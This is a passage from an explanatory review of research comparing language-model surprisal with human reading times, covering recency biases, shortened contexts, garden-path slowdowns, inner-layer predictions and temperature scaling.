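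The words that people guessed correctly on the first presentation of one passage were mostly the ones GPT-2 also predicted correctly (r = 0.87). The correlation fell to 0.24 on the second presentation and 0.05 on the third. People improved a little each time, while GPT-2 was almost perfect after one presentation.

The correlation drops partly because a model that is right nearly everywhere has little variation left to correlate with anything. The gap in accuracy is better evidence, especially since the task helped people. They knew that passages would repeat, they saw the correct word after each mistake, and half of each person's prompts came at the same points in every presentation.

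Vaidya and colleagues traced GPT-2's performance to induction heads. When the current token has occurred before, these attention heads give a high weight to the token that followed it last time. One passage contains "washing dogs", so when "washing" appears again, an induction head retrieves "dogs". This pattern appears abruptly in the sixth of GPT-2's 12 layers.

The researchers then added a recency bias, which lowers the attention scores of distant tokens, to one layer at a time. They tuned its strength to people's guesses on one passage and tested it on the other four. In the sixth layer, the bias raised the model's correlation with people by about 0.2 on repeated presentations and lowered it by about 0.03 on first presentations. It also raised perplexity on ordinary stories by more than 40 per cent. Vaidya and colleagues infer that some of GPT-2's general predictive ability comes from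 superhuman recall. But GPT-2 had not trained with the bias, so some of the damage may come from adding it suddenly.

### Rereading

In *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking*, Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues (2024) studied repetition in reading using eye-tracking data from 360 people, each of whom read ten newspaper articles and then reread two of them. Of the 30 language models they tested, they chose Pythia-70M, the smallest, because its surprisals fit the reading times best.

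They first computed surprisal from the current paragraph alone, as if the reader had never seen it before. These surprisals still predicted which words took longer on the second reading, though less well than on the first. Then they gave the model the whole paragraph before its repetition, to match what readers had experienced. Surprisal fell almost to zero on every word and, in nearly all cases, no longer predicted reading times. The results were similar for a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, and when other paragraphs came between the two copies.

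Oh and Linzen interpret this as evidence that people speed up less than they would with a verbatim memory of the text. The total speed-up is a weak test of that, because at 2 to 4 milliseconds per bit, removing all the surprisal from a 5-bit word would shorten its reading time by only 10 to 20 milliseconds. The pattern across words is a better test. A reader with such a memory would expect every word equally, so surprisal computed without the first reading should have stopped predicting reading times.

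Gruteke Klein and colleagues also consider the possibility that reading times depend on things surprisal can't capture. In that case, even a model with human-like memory would predict rereading times poorly. That would count against Levy's view that surprisal is a causal bottleneck.

Human memory for a text does not simply fade with distance either. Meiri and Berzak (2024), in *Déjà Vu*, analysed the same readers and found that they spent less time on each word and skipped more words when rereading. In ordinary reading, the benefit was slightly smaller when other articles came between the two readings, but it did not differ measurably between two intervening articles and ten.

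These experiments show that models remember wording better than people do, but they don't show that this memory causes larger models to fit reading times worse. Pythia-70M fit reading times best of the 30 models, yet its surprisals also fell sharply on repeated text. Memory could still contribute if larger models make better use of earlier words in ordinary text, as Oh and colleagues found for rare words.

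### Shortening the context

If models diverge from readers because they use too much context, removing some of it should improve the fit. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues tested this on first-pass durations from the Dundee Corpus in *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like* (2022). They computed each word's surprisal from the whole sentence so far, then from only the last few words. The table shows the average gain in log-likelihood per word, multiplied by 1,000.

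| Preceding words available | GPT-2 Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole sentence so far | 6.9 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| 9 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 7.5 | 7.4 |

When the models saw only one preceding word, the gain for GPT-2 XL rose by about a third, from 5.6 to 7.4. The gain for the smallest model rose by only a tenth, so most of the difference between the two disappeared. Two small models that the researchers trained on English Wikipedia did not improve significantly. All three Japanese models improved, including the small ones, which is consistent with the early reversal that Kuribayashi and his colleagues had found in Japanese.

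Nearly all of GPT-2 XL's improvement came from removing words between two and six places back, which a reader has only just read and probably still remembers. Removing only more distant words, by cutting the context to nine words, changed almost nothing, although the average word in the corpus has 13 words before it in its sentence.

Kuribayashi and colleagues point out that a shorter context also makes a model less confident, and that lowering its confidence in some other way might improve the fit as much. They do not claim that people predict from one word, and the Spanish study of Chilean readers also suggests that longer context matters.

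### Training models to forget

A model trained with its full context may behave oddly when it loses part of that context. To avoid this, Clark, Oh and Schuler trained small models with a recency bias from the start (*Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times*, 2024). They used a two-layer version of Pythia's design and about two billion training tokens, the amount at which fit to reading times had peaked in earlier work.

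Their most successful method, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to distance. The penalty per token ranges from 1/4 to 1/256 across heads. At 1/4, the score of a word 20 tokens back falls by 5, which cuts its weight by a factor of about 150 relative to an equally good match at the current position. At 1/256, the same word loses only about 8 per cent of its weight. Some heads therefore concentrate on nearby words, while others can still give weight to distant ones.

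Across six English datasets, ALiBi raised the total gain by 19 per cent, from 2,149 to 2,553 (p < 0.001). About 60 per cent of the improvement came from GECO, which uses an Agatha Christie novel, and almost none came from Dundee. Giving every attention head the same penalty helped less, raising the total to 2,288 at best.

Adding ALiBi only after training lowered the total to 2,088. De Varda and Marelli reported in 2024 that a different recency bias improved the fit of an already trained GPT-2, but Clark and colleagues could not generally replicate this. In their tests, that bias slightly reduced the total whether they added it before or after training.

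Thamma and Heilbron (2025) obtained the opposite result in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*. They trained pairs of small models on 10 million or 100 million words, no more than a child might experience. The models in each pair differed only in whether attention to earlier words decayed. Decay that began immediately made the models worse at predicting text and caused spelling errors. When the last ten tokens (about seven words) stayed intact, the forgetful models predicted text slightly better than the ordinary ones and scored 1 to 2 percentage points higher on a grammar test.

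But the forgetful models fit reading times worse. The gain fell by an average of 176 on Natural Stories and 17 on Dundee with the smaller training set, and by 98 and 18 with the larger one. The fit worsened most on rare words, but not because the predicted reading times were too short, as the frequency account would imply.

Thamma and Heilbron suggest that Clark and colleagues got a different result partly because ALiBi's penalties are trainable, but Clark and colleagues fixed theirs in advance. A more plausible reason is that Clark and colleagues used a mixture of penalties, while Thamma and Heilbron applied the same decay everywhere. The two studies clearly conflict only on Natural Stories, where ALiBi raised the gain from 66 to 109.

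In *Beyond Static and Linear*, Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of forgetting under the same conditions. They trained models with two or four layers on three bodies of text, making six settings, and tested how well the models fit reading times in the same six English datasets that Clark and colleagues used. No forgetting method fit significantly better than an ordinary Transformer in any setting. Models that could attend to only the last two, three or five tokens in each layer fit significantly worse in all six settings.

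ALiBi did better than the ordinary model in only two settings, and neither difference was significant. It did worse in every two-layer setting, including one that also used two billion tokens from Pythia's training dataset, so the improvement Clark and colleagues found may depend on details of the model or the regression.

A method that forgets according to content ranked highest in five of the six settings. In one version, the model learns a value between 0 and 1 for each token. A value of 0.5 halves the weight of everything before the token, while a value near 1 barely changes it. Bu and colleagues treat the ranking as tentative support for the idea that intervening words disrupt memory more than distance does.

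The curve from the English studies may explain some of the disagreement. For Bu and colleagues' models and most of Clark and colleagues' models, lower perplexity still went with a better fit. Forgetting could therefore help by making a model a better predictor, and Clark and colleagues' best model had lower perplexity than the ordinary one. GPT-2 XL is well past the peak, so its fit can improve when it loses information. This does not explain Thamma and Heilbron's result, because their forgetful models predicted text better and reading times worse. None of the three studies trained a model large enough to test whether forgetting would reverse the decline in fit past the peak.

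### Interference between similar words

People also confuse words that they still remember. In "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", the dog chased the cat, the cat loved the rat, and the rat ate the malt. Readers struggle at "ate" because they can confuse its subject, "the rat", with the other two nouns. Oh and Linzen report that language models' surprisals fail to predict this slowdown. In a 2022 study, Hahn and colleagues reduced the mismatch by randomly deleting words from the model's context, with probabilities that depended on each word's frequency and position.

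A similar confusion affects grammatical agreement. People sometimes accept "The keys on the table is rusty" because they take "table" as the subject. Transformers make this error much less often, according to a 2024 study by Arehalli and Linzen. One possible reason is that their many attention heads can retrieve several earlier words at once. In support of this, Timkey and Linzen found in 2023 that a model with only one attention head was sensitive to misleading nouns. But in an earlier study that Clark and colleagues cite, a misleading noun also lowered GPT-2's surprisal at an ungrammatical verb.

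Oh and Linzen suggest that a similar ability to track several structures at once may explain why models underestimate the difficulty of garden-path sentences.

### Forgetting or short word sequences?

If a model fits reading times better when its context is shortened, that is weak evidence of humanlike forgetting. A model limited to one preceding word is close to a word-pair model, and the n-gram account predicts that such a model will fit reading times well even if readers forget nothing. The agreement error is ambiguous for the same reason, because a model given only the word "table" will also assign a high probability to "is".

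Oh and Linzen propose experiments with texts that require readers to recall a list or a character's name. Such a text could separate the two explanations if the words just before the name stayed the same. For example, a story could introduce a Dr Okafor and later include the sentence "She had promised to call Dr Okafor". Researchers could vary the number of other doctors in the story and the amount of text between the two mentions, from 50 words to 5,000.

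An ordinary Transformer should predict the second "Okafor" easily at any distance within its context window. For a pure n-gram model, the name should be equally hard to predict at every distance, because the words "call Dr" never change. If readers predict from a fading memory, they should read the name quickly after a short gap and more slowly after a long one. If similar words interfere with memory, mentioning more doctors should slow readers down even when the gap stays the same.

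The experiment would also need sentences where the name reappears but readers have no reason to expect it. People may recognize a recently read word faster even when they did not predict it, and this effect would also fade with distance.

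## Why do misleading sentences slow people more than models predict?

The opening of a garden-path sentence suggests one structure, but the sentence turns out to have another. People slow down sharply at the word that reveals the mistake. Language models also give that word a low probability, but their surprisals predict only a small part of the slowdown. Recent experiments suggest that readers spend extra time repairing the wrong reading, on top of the time it takes to process an unlikely word. The experiments also suggest that Oh and Linzen's explanation, that models can track more structures at once than people can, accounts for little of the gap.

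### From the first reading to the repair

In "The old man the boat", "old" looks like an adjective and "man" like the noun it describes. By the third word, most readers have taken "the old man" as the subject and expect a verb, as in "The old man slept".

In "The old man the boat", readers who take "man" as a noun don't expect the second "the". *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (Zhou, Stanojević and Hale, 2026) treats this word as ruling out the noun reading. That reading could still work in a longer sentence, such as "The old man the boat carried was asleep". But in many self-paced reading experiments, dashes show how many words are left, so readers can see that only one word remains, which is too few for such an ending.

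The reader has to reinterpret "the old" as "old people" and "man" as a verb meaning "to crew", so that the sentence means "old people crew the boat".

Surprisal theory has no separate repair step. It assumes that the correct reading was available all along with a low probability, and that the second "the" takes longer only because it was improbable. Suppose that after "man" a reader gives the correct reading a probability of 1/1,024, and that "the" follows half the time on that reading. If "the" is almost impossible on the wrong reading, its overall probability is about 1/2,048, or 11 bits of surprisal. At 2 to 4 milliseconds per bit, the word should take 22 to 44 milliseconds longer to read than one certain to come next.

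### Predicting the slowdown from ordinary sentences

If surprisal explains the whole slowdown, each bit should add the same reading time in a garden-path sentence as in any other. Van Schijndel and Linzen (2021) tested this in *Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty*. They used ordinary sentences from the same experiments to estimate how many milliseconds each bit adds, then applied that rate to the surprisals of garden-path sentences to predict their reading times.

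One example begins "Even though the girl phoned the instructor was very upset". Readers first take "the instructor" as the person she phoned, and a comma after "phoned" prevents the mistake. An earlier experiment found that sentences of this type slowed readers by 70 milliseconds. To predict that slowdown at 4 milliseconds per bit, a model would have to assign "was" 17.5 more bits of surprisal without the comma than with it, making the word about 185,000 times less probable.

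Van Schijndel and Linzen compared surprisals from LSTMs with reading times from about 300 people. The surprisals correctly predicted a slowdown for three types of garden-path sentence, but underestimated its size in all three. They also ranked two of the types in the wrong order, though the study had too few participants to rank all three reliably.

In *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with 2,000 people. They wrote 24 sets of sentences in which the same word, such as "remained", reveals the reader's mistake in all three types of misleading sentence. The table shows how much longer people took to read the next word than they did in a clear version of the sentence.

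| Misleading sentence | What makes it clear | Observed slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm | "who was" before "fed" | 202 ms |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm | a comma after "attacked" | 150 ms |
| The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm | "that" after "found" | 64 ms |

In the first sentence, someone fed the lamb to the girl. For sentences like it, an LSTM predicted a slowdown of 6.6 milliseconds and the smallest GPT-2 model predicted 7.1, both about a thirtieth of the slowdown measured in people. For the "found" type, the real slowdown was about ten times the prediction. Neither model predicted clearly different slowdowns for the three types, although the "fed" sentences were much harder for people than the "found" sentences.

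The models greatly underestimate the slowdown. In ordinary sentences, each extra bit of GPT-2 surprisal added about 1.1 milliseconds to the reading time of the word itself and another 1.1 to that of the next word. At that rate, to produce a slowdown of 202 milliseconds after "remained", the surprisals of that word and the next would have to rise by roughly 180 bits in total. Even a word with a probability of 1 in 33 million has a surprisal of only 25 bits.

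Part of the gap depends on the statistical method. When Huang and colleagues analysed the logarithms of the reading times, the estimated slowdowns fell by about half, but they were still 3 to 27 times as large as predicted across all the sentence types with a clear effect.

### A gap at every model size

The LSTM and GPT-2 made almost the same prediction for the "fed" sentences, although GPT-2 is the stronger predictor and was trained on far more text. In *Revisiting Real-Time Digging-In Effects*, Maina-Kilaas and Levy (2026) found a similar gap between human slowdowns and model predictions with 16 models, including newer ones from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families. They tested sentences like the "attacked" example. In the Maze task, people took about 450 milliseconds longer to choose the revealing word, while the models predicted about 155 on average. In self-paced reading, people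 slowed by about 69 milliseconds when that word was not the last in the sentence, while the models predicted about 13. The models' predictions for words elsewhere in the sentences were accurate on average.

The gap also grows as models get stronger. *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty* (Timkey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 409 sets of surprisals from six model families. Models with more parameters or more training data consistently predicted smaller slowdowns.

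This trend resembles inverse scaling, but it is not the source of the gap. Weaker models can fit reading times well on ordinary English text, but even the weakest predict far too little slowdown on garden-path sentences, and further training widens the gap. Two models that randomly lost earlier words did no better than the others, so simulating forgetting does not help either.

### Do people keep fewer readings open?

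A model's surprisal at "remained" could be low because the model keeps alternative readings in memory better than people do. In the example of the old man, nearly all the probability of the second "the" comes from the correct reading. If a reader has dropped that reading, and "the" has a probability of 1/65,536 on the wrong one, its surprisal rises from 11 bits to 16.

In *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026) tested whether this effect is large enough. GPT-2 never builds sentence structures explicitly, so researchers can't easily control how many it represents. The study therefore used recurrent neural network grammars, which predict each word together with a parse, an explicit analysis of the sentence's structure. After each word, a search procedure keeps the most probable parses and discards the rest. The probability of the next word is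 its average probability across the remaining parses, weighted by how probable each parse is.

The researchers trained 20 such models and varied the number of parses the models kept from 1 to 1,000. They then predicted reading times for the sentences Huang and colleagues had used, again with a rate estimated from ordinary sentences.

Keeping fewer parses generally increased the predicted slowdown, which was largest with about 2 to 10 parses. With only one parse, parsing was so poor that the revealing word was about equally improbable in the misleading and clear sentences. But at every setting, the predicted slowdown was far smaller than the real one.

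The researchers also forced the models into the wrong reading by keeping 1,000 parses, removing every one that matched the correct reading, and computing surprisal from the rest. This should predict the largest slowdown that a limit on parses can produce, but the prediction was still much smaller than readers' actual slowdown. The models gave the revealing word too high a probability even under the wrong reading, where that word is ungrammatical.

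A limit on parses also made the models fit ordinary sentences worse, so no single limit would suit both ordinary and misleading sentences. A stricter parser that kept only the wrong reading would not explain the slowdown either. It would give "remained" a probability of zero and therefore an infinite surprisal, which can't be used to predict how long a reader needs to recover.

### The cost of repair

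Older theories of reading assume that people follow one or a few interpretations of a sentence and rebuild its structure when those fail. In self-paced reading, participants can't look back, so any rebuilding has to rely on memory and appears as a delay. Eye tracking can show whether readers look back or read on.

Timkey and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 368 people reading the sentences that Huang and colleagues had used. The table compares misleading sentences with clear ones at the revealing word, averaged over the three types.

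| Measure | People | Closest model prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the word before reading on | 17 ms longer | 12 ms longer |
| Rate of looking back from the word | 92% higher | 8% higher |
| Time to get past the word after looking back | 313 ms longer | 29 ms longer |

When readers moved on, surprisal came close to explaining the slowdown. The main exception was the word after the revealing one in the "fed" type, where people slowed by 33 milliseconds and GPT-2 predicted 11. When readers looked back, surprisal explained very little. Timkey and colleagues conclude that it captures the effort of routine reading but not the effort of detecting or correcting a mistake.

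They also checked whether the error came from assuming that every bit of surprisal adds the same amount of reading time. For words with a GPT-2 surprisal of 12 to 15 bits, they measured how long readers took to get past the following word when they looked back from it. The average was 802 milliseconds in ordinary sentences and 1,840 in misleading ones. No rule that converts these surprisals into reading times can fit both averages, even if each additional bit adds more time than the last.

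This is the best evidence that repairing a sentence adds a separate delay, but some readers may look back because two interpretations conflict or because they can't retrieve an earlier word. Some readers who don't look back may never notice the problem. In the self-paced experiment, people answered questions such as "Did the girl feed the lamb?" correctly 44 per cent of the time after a misleading "fed" sentence, compared with 78 per cent after a clear one.

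The error in "the doctors stops working" can't be repaired by reading the sentence differently. It slowed people by 57 milliseconds, much less than the grammatical "fed" and "attacked" sentences did. An improbable word therefore seems to slow readers more when they have to revise the sentence's structure. But Huang and colleagues note that readers may simply have dismissed the error as a typo.

It is not clear what determines how hard it is to recover from a wrong reading. One account is that a wrong reading gets stronger the longer a reader holds it. Maina-Kilaas and Levy tested this by adding words before the word that reveals the mistake, for example by changing "the policy" to "the policy for hiring". They found no reliable increase in difficulty.

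Zhou and colleagues tried to measure the revision itself. They trained a parser to assign probabilities to all possible structures of a sentence, then calculated how far these probabilities shifted at each word. At the second "the" in "The old man the boat", most of the probability should move from structures where "man" is a noun to structures where it is a verb. The structures contain no words, so "The dog chased the cat" and "The dog chased the table" can require similar revisions even though "table" is much more surprising.

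When relative entropy measures the shift, surprisal splits into two parts:

surprisal = shift in beliefs about structure + remaining surprisal of the word once those beliefs have shifted

Neither part can be negative, so the shift can't exceed the surprisal. Zhou and colleagues therefore also used related measures that give more weight to changes among the most probable structures. These came closer to the human slowdowns and ranked the three types of garden path correctly, which word surprisal did not. They still underestimated the slowdowns, and they were no better than other measures at predicting which sentences within a type were hardest. Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022) had found something similar in *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty*. Giving the predictability of structure its own weight increased the predicted slowdowns,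 but they were still far too small.

### A model trained on the slowdowns

The models in these studies may also have the wrong probabilities. In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) asked whether any language model could account for the slowdowns through surprisal alone. They built one by training GPT-2 further on the reading times that Huang and colleagues had collected.

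At each step, the researchers used words outside the difficult region to estimate how much reading time each bit of surprisal adds. They used this estimate to predict the reading times of all the words, then adjusted the model's weights to reduce the error. A penalty kept the time per bit near its original value. Without the penalty, the model could lower the surprisal of ordinary words, which raised the time per bit and inflated the predicted slowdowns.

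Yoshida and colleagues tested each model on sentences whose ambiguous verbs and revealing words had not appeared in this training. The table shows how much of the human slowdown the smallest GPT-2 model predicted on the word after the revealing one.

| Sentence type | Before training on reading times | After |
|---|---|---|
| "fed" | 7% | 73% |
| "attacked" | 15% | 73% |
| "found" | 19% | 83% |

The model generalized beyond the sentences it was trained on. When it was trained only on the "fed" type, its predicted slowdown for the "found" type rose from 9.6 to 51.5 milliseconds. Training on all three types also improved its fit to three collections of reading times for ordinary text.

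The method could not reproduce every kind of difficulty. People read "attacked" more slowly in "The reporter that the senator attacked" than in "The reporter that attacked the senator". Many researchers attribute this difference to memory. After training on such pairs, the best model reproduced only 22 per cent of the difference, and the fit to ordinary text mostly got worse.

Yoshida and colleagues thus show that the failure of existing models does not rule out an explanation based on surprisal, and it is unclear whether any reading-time result could. They do not show that the new model's predictions match readers' expectations. If the reading times include time spent repairing a misreading, training on them will turn that time into surprisal. Training also made the model worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity on the Natural Stories texts from 53 to 80. That alone doesn't count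 against the model, since readers' expectations may differ from the statistics of text.

The eye-tracking results are harder to reconcile with the new model. Ordinary GPT-2 surprisals already come close to predicting the slowdown of readers who move on without rereading, so the new model's surprisals, which are several times larger, would probably overestimate it. Yoshida and colleagues used only self-paced reading times, which can't separate these readers from those who would have looked back. Researchers could test the new model on the eye-tracking data. If its probabilities match readers' expectations, it should predict the large increase in rereading without overestimating the small slowdown of those who read on.

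## Does the divergence depend on how model expectations are measured?

Researchers usually measure a model's expectation of a word by taking token probabilities from its final layer and adding up the surprisals of the word's tokens. They then fit a linear relationship between the total and reading time. Changing any of these steps could change how well large models fit reading times. Taking the probabilities from inner layers makes the biggest difference, because large models then fit most reading data about as well as small ones. None of the other changes is known to remove the decline in fit as models get larger.

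### Predictions from inner layers

Normally, only the vector from a Transformer's last layer becomes a prediction. The logit lens, a tool for studying the inside of networks, applies the final prediction step to an earlier vector:

P_l = softmax(W × LayerNorm(h_l))

Here h_l is the vector after layer l, and LayerNorm rescales its numbers to a standard range. The matrix W has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, so multiplying it by the rescaled vector gives one score per token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. P_l is the prediction the network would make if it skipped all its later layers. W may not decode inner vectors well, so a refinement called the tuned lens adjusts them first. It is trained on ordinary text to match the network's final prediction, using no data about readers.

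*Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) compares surprisal from every layer of 30 models with 15 collections of human data. The models had 14 million to 72 billion parameters and 6 to 80 layers. The table shows the average gain in log-likelihood per word, multiplied by 1,000, for two tasks that used the same Natural Stories texts.

| Task | First fifth of layers | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
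|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-paced reading | 9.85 | 9.75 | 8.44 | 5.68 | 2.67 |
| Maze | 1.18 | 3.00 | 5.69 | 12.06 | 23.77 |

The earliest layers gave nearly four times the gain of the latest for self-paced reading, but the latest gave about 20 times the gain of the earliest for the Maze task. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that choosing between two words, as the Maze task requires, makes people use more of the context than ordinary reading does.

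First-pass durations mostly resembled self-paced reading, while the N400 tended to fit later layers. But on one set of isolated sentences, even first-pass durations fit the last layers best. On one set of N400 data, the first fifth of the layers fit best with the logit lens and the last fifth with the tuned lens, so changing the lens can reverse the result.

When the researchers used each model's best layer, larger models generally fit the human data as well as smaller ones or better. Across datasets, the correlation between model size and gain in fit was positive on average (p < 0.05). But in the Maze task on the Natural Stories texts, larger models still fit worse, even at their best layers. In a test of multilingual models on 13 languages, an inner layer fit best in about 85 per cent of cases, but larger models still fit worse in several languages.

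The early layers seem to fit reading times because they make simpler predictions. Their surprisals resembled those of a word-pair model, as expected from Michaelov and Levy's n-gram account, and the resemblance weakened in deeper layers. On the Dundee Corpus, replacing the final layer with the best inner layer reduced errors most on long and rare words.

The inner-layer result is compatible with the rise and fall in the English studies, because an early layer of a large model is a weaker predictor than the whole model, and weaker predictors tend to fit reading times better. Kuribayashi and colleagues add the finding that a large model still computes such predictions on the way to its output, although the output itself still diverges from readers' expectations.

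### Choosing the layer in advance

Riccio and Maturo (2026) point out in *The Depth of a Prediction* that Kuribayashi and colleagues picked the best layer separately for each dataset and measure, then scored that layer on the same data. This favours large models, which have more layers to choose from. Even if layers differed only by chance, the best of 80 would usually beat the best of six.

Luck is unlikely to explain the whole result, because in models with more than a billion parameters, typically about 80 per cent of the layers beat the best final-layer result from the same model family. Fewer Pythia layers did so on the Dundee Corpus, with about a third in two of the models and none in another.

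Hayakawa and Saggion (2026), in *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*, tested the choice of layer on text that was not used to choose it. They used eye-tracking data from people reading 12 encyclopedia-style texts in English, their second language, and compared the readers in the top and bottom quarters of vocabulary scores. For each of 12 models, they chose the best inner layer on 11 texts and used it to predict first-pass durations on the twelfth, repeating this with each text held out in turn.

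The chosen layer predicted reading times better than the final layer in 21 of 24 comparisons, so its advantage is not just a result of picking the layer after seeing the results. But the advantage was small. Even in the most favourable case, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, using the chosen layer reduced the average error for readers with low vocabulary scores only from roughly 8.9 to 8.7 per cent. A regression with only word length and frequency had an error of about 9.0 per cent.

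These results do not show that larger models fit better when the layer is fixed in advance. For both groups of readers, the largest model fit better than the smallest in the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, but slightly worse in Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. All 12 models have at least 4 billion parameters, so the comparison leaves out the small models that fit English reading times best.

The study is also one of the few to test newer models. Their final-layer surprisals hardly improved predictions based on length and frequency, and for the low-vocabulary readers, adding surprisal from the largest Qwen model made the predictions slightly worse. This is consistent with the decline continuing in newer models, but the evidence is weak because the readers were not native speakers and small models might have done no better on the same texts.

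In *Probing for Reading Times*, Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) tested regressions on held-out texts in five languages, but their largest model has only 1.3 billion parameters. Surprisal usually predicted reading times best when it came from the last few layers, so the benefit of taking it from early layers may be limited to larger models. In English, the vectors of early layers predicted first fixations and first-pass durations better than any surprisal did, though a vector of 2,048 numbers has the advantage of length discussed earlier. A single surprisal value predicted total reading time on the Provo Corpus better than the vectors did.

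People's guesses seem to match the final layers too. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues applied the logit lens to GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words. In all three, the probabilities from the final layer correlated best with people's cloze answers. People have time to think in a cloze task, so this agrees with the Maze result.

### When a prediction settles

Riccio and Maturo chose the best layer using only the data on which they fitted each regression. They then asked whether the course of a prediction through the layers adds anything to the prediction from any one layer. Their measure, resolution depth, is the average position at which a word's surprisal changes, with larger changes counting for more:

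D = Σ vᵢ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁| / Σ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁|

Here sᵢ is the surprisal after layer i, s₀ is the surprisal before the first layer, and vᵢ is the midpoint of step i on a scale from 0 to 1. In a four-layer network, suppose one word's surprisal falls from 12 bits to 4 in the first layer and then stays there, so its depth is 1/8. Another word's surprisal stays at 12 bits until the last layer, where it falls to 4, so its depth is 7/8. An ordinary analysis would treat the two words as equally surprising because both end at 4 bits.

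Across eight English datasets and ten models, readers spent longer on words that settled late, and on the words that followed them, than on equally surprising words that settled early. Adding resolution depth improved predictions on held-out text (p = 0.001), but the gain was only about 2 per cent as large as the gain from final-layer surprisal.

The effect also depends on the dataset. The result for GPT-2 came almost entirely from OneStop, a collection of newspaper articles, and the result for Pythia came mostly from Natural Stories. When Riccio and Maturo treated the eight datasets as a sample of all possible ones, the average gain was not distinguishable from zero (p = 0.37).

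If the effect is real, it could mean that words take more effort to process when they need more computation, regardless of their probability. That would contradict Levy's view of surprisal as a causal bottleneck. Alternatively, the reader's own probabilities might lie somewhere between those of the different layers, which would be consistent with Levy's view.

The same study repeats the basic comparison on a wider range of English texts than earlier work used. With final-layer surprisal, the gain shrank with model size in 18 of the 24 combinations of model family and dataset.

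### Flattening the probabilities

Large models might fit badly because they are too confident. Temperature scaling can make a model less confident. It divides the model's scores by a number T before softmax, so each probability p becomes p^(1/T), divided by the sum of these powers over all tokens. At T = 1 nothing changes, and higher values spread the probability more evenly.

*Temperature-scaling surprisal estimates improve fit to human reading times* (Liu, Škrjanec and Demberg, 2023) illustrates temperature scaling with two distributions over five words. In the first, one word has a probability of 0.8 and the other four have 0.05 each. Scaling at T = 2 takes the square root of each probability and divides it by the sum of the roots. Here √0.8 is 0.894 and √0.05 is 0.224, so the five roots add up to 1.789 and the most likely word's probability falls from 0.8 to 0.894 / 1.789 = 0.5.

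| Original probabilities | Probabilities at T = 2 | Surprisal of the likeliest word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125 | rises from 0.32 to 1.00 bits |
| 0.80, 0.20, 0, 0, 0 | 0.67, 0.33, 0, 0, 0 | rises from 0.32 to 0.58 bits |

Flattening makes likely words less probable and usually makes unlikely words more probable. In the first row, the surprisal of a word with probability 0.05 drops from 4.3 bits to 3. The most likely word has the same surprisal in both rows before flattening, but flattening raises it more when there are more competing words.

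Liu and colleagues tested the four sizes of GPT-2 on first-pass durations from the Dundee Corpus and self-paced reading times from Natural Stories and the Brown Corpus. Flattening improved the fit in every case, with the best temperatures between 2.5 and 3.25. The gain rose by 23 to 43 per cent on Dundee, 60 to 89 per cent on Natural Stories and 14 to 24 per cent on Brown. The largest model improved most on all three, which reduced inverse scaling, but smaller models still fit better when each model was at its best temperature.

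Poor calibration can't explain why larger models fit worse, although the improvement might suggest that these models misjudge how likely words are. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the tokens to which it gives a probability of 30 per cent are correct 30 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues found that all four models were well calibrated and that the largest had the lowest calibration error on every dataset.

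The temperatures that best predicted reading times made calibration much worse, raising the smallest model's calibration error from less than 2 per cent to between 29 and 36 per cent. The probabilities that best predict reading times are therefore very different from those that best describe text.

Probabilities flattened by a higher temperature may not reflect readers' expectations either. Jacobs and Grobol found that models already give people's most common cloze answers too little probability, and flattening would usually lower it further. A temperature that improves the fit to reading times would then worsen the match with people's guesses.

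### From tokens to words

Most of the benefit of temperature scaling came from words that the model splits into several tokens. Liu and colleagues suspect that this benefit may be an artefact of the splitting. If a rare word is a single token, flattening the probability distribution tends to raise the word's probability and lower its surprisal. If the word is split into several tokens, each may be fairly predictable once the previous one has appeared, and flattening then adds surprisal to each one.

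Suppose a name has four tokens, and each of the last three has a probability of 0.8 with four equal competitors, as in the first row of the table. Flattening at T = 2 adds 0.68 bits to the surprisal of each of these three tokens, or about 2 bits in total. The name's surprisal rises because of how the tokenizer split it, even if readers recognize the name as a whole.

Long, rare words and names often have several tokens, and they are also the words whose reading times large models underestimate. Flattening could therefore correct the error by accident. Liu and colleagues propose training a model whose vocabulary includes every word in the reading datasets as a single token. An easier check would be to add each word's token count to the baseline regression and see how much of the improvement remains.

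Another problem is that GPT-2 and similar models attach the space before a word to that word's first token, so only the next token shows whether a word has ended. After the token "car", for example, the text might continue with "pet". Adding up a word's token surprisals ignores this uncertainty.

In the earlier example, "car" had a probability of 1/64 and "carpet" had 1/64 × 1/16 = 1/1,024. These can't both be right as probabilities of whole words, because both words begin with the token "car", so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1/64. If the model gives a 3/4 probability that a new word starts after "car", the word "car" has a probability of 1/64 × 3/4 and a surprisal of 6.4 bits instead of 6. The full correction also divides by the probability that the previous word had ended.

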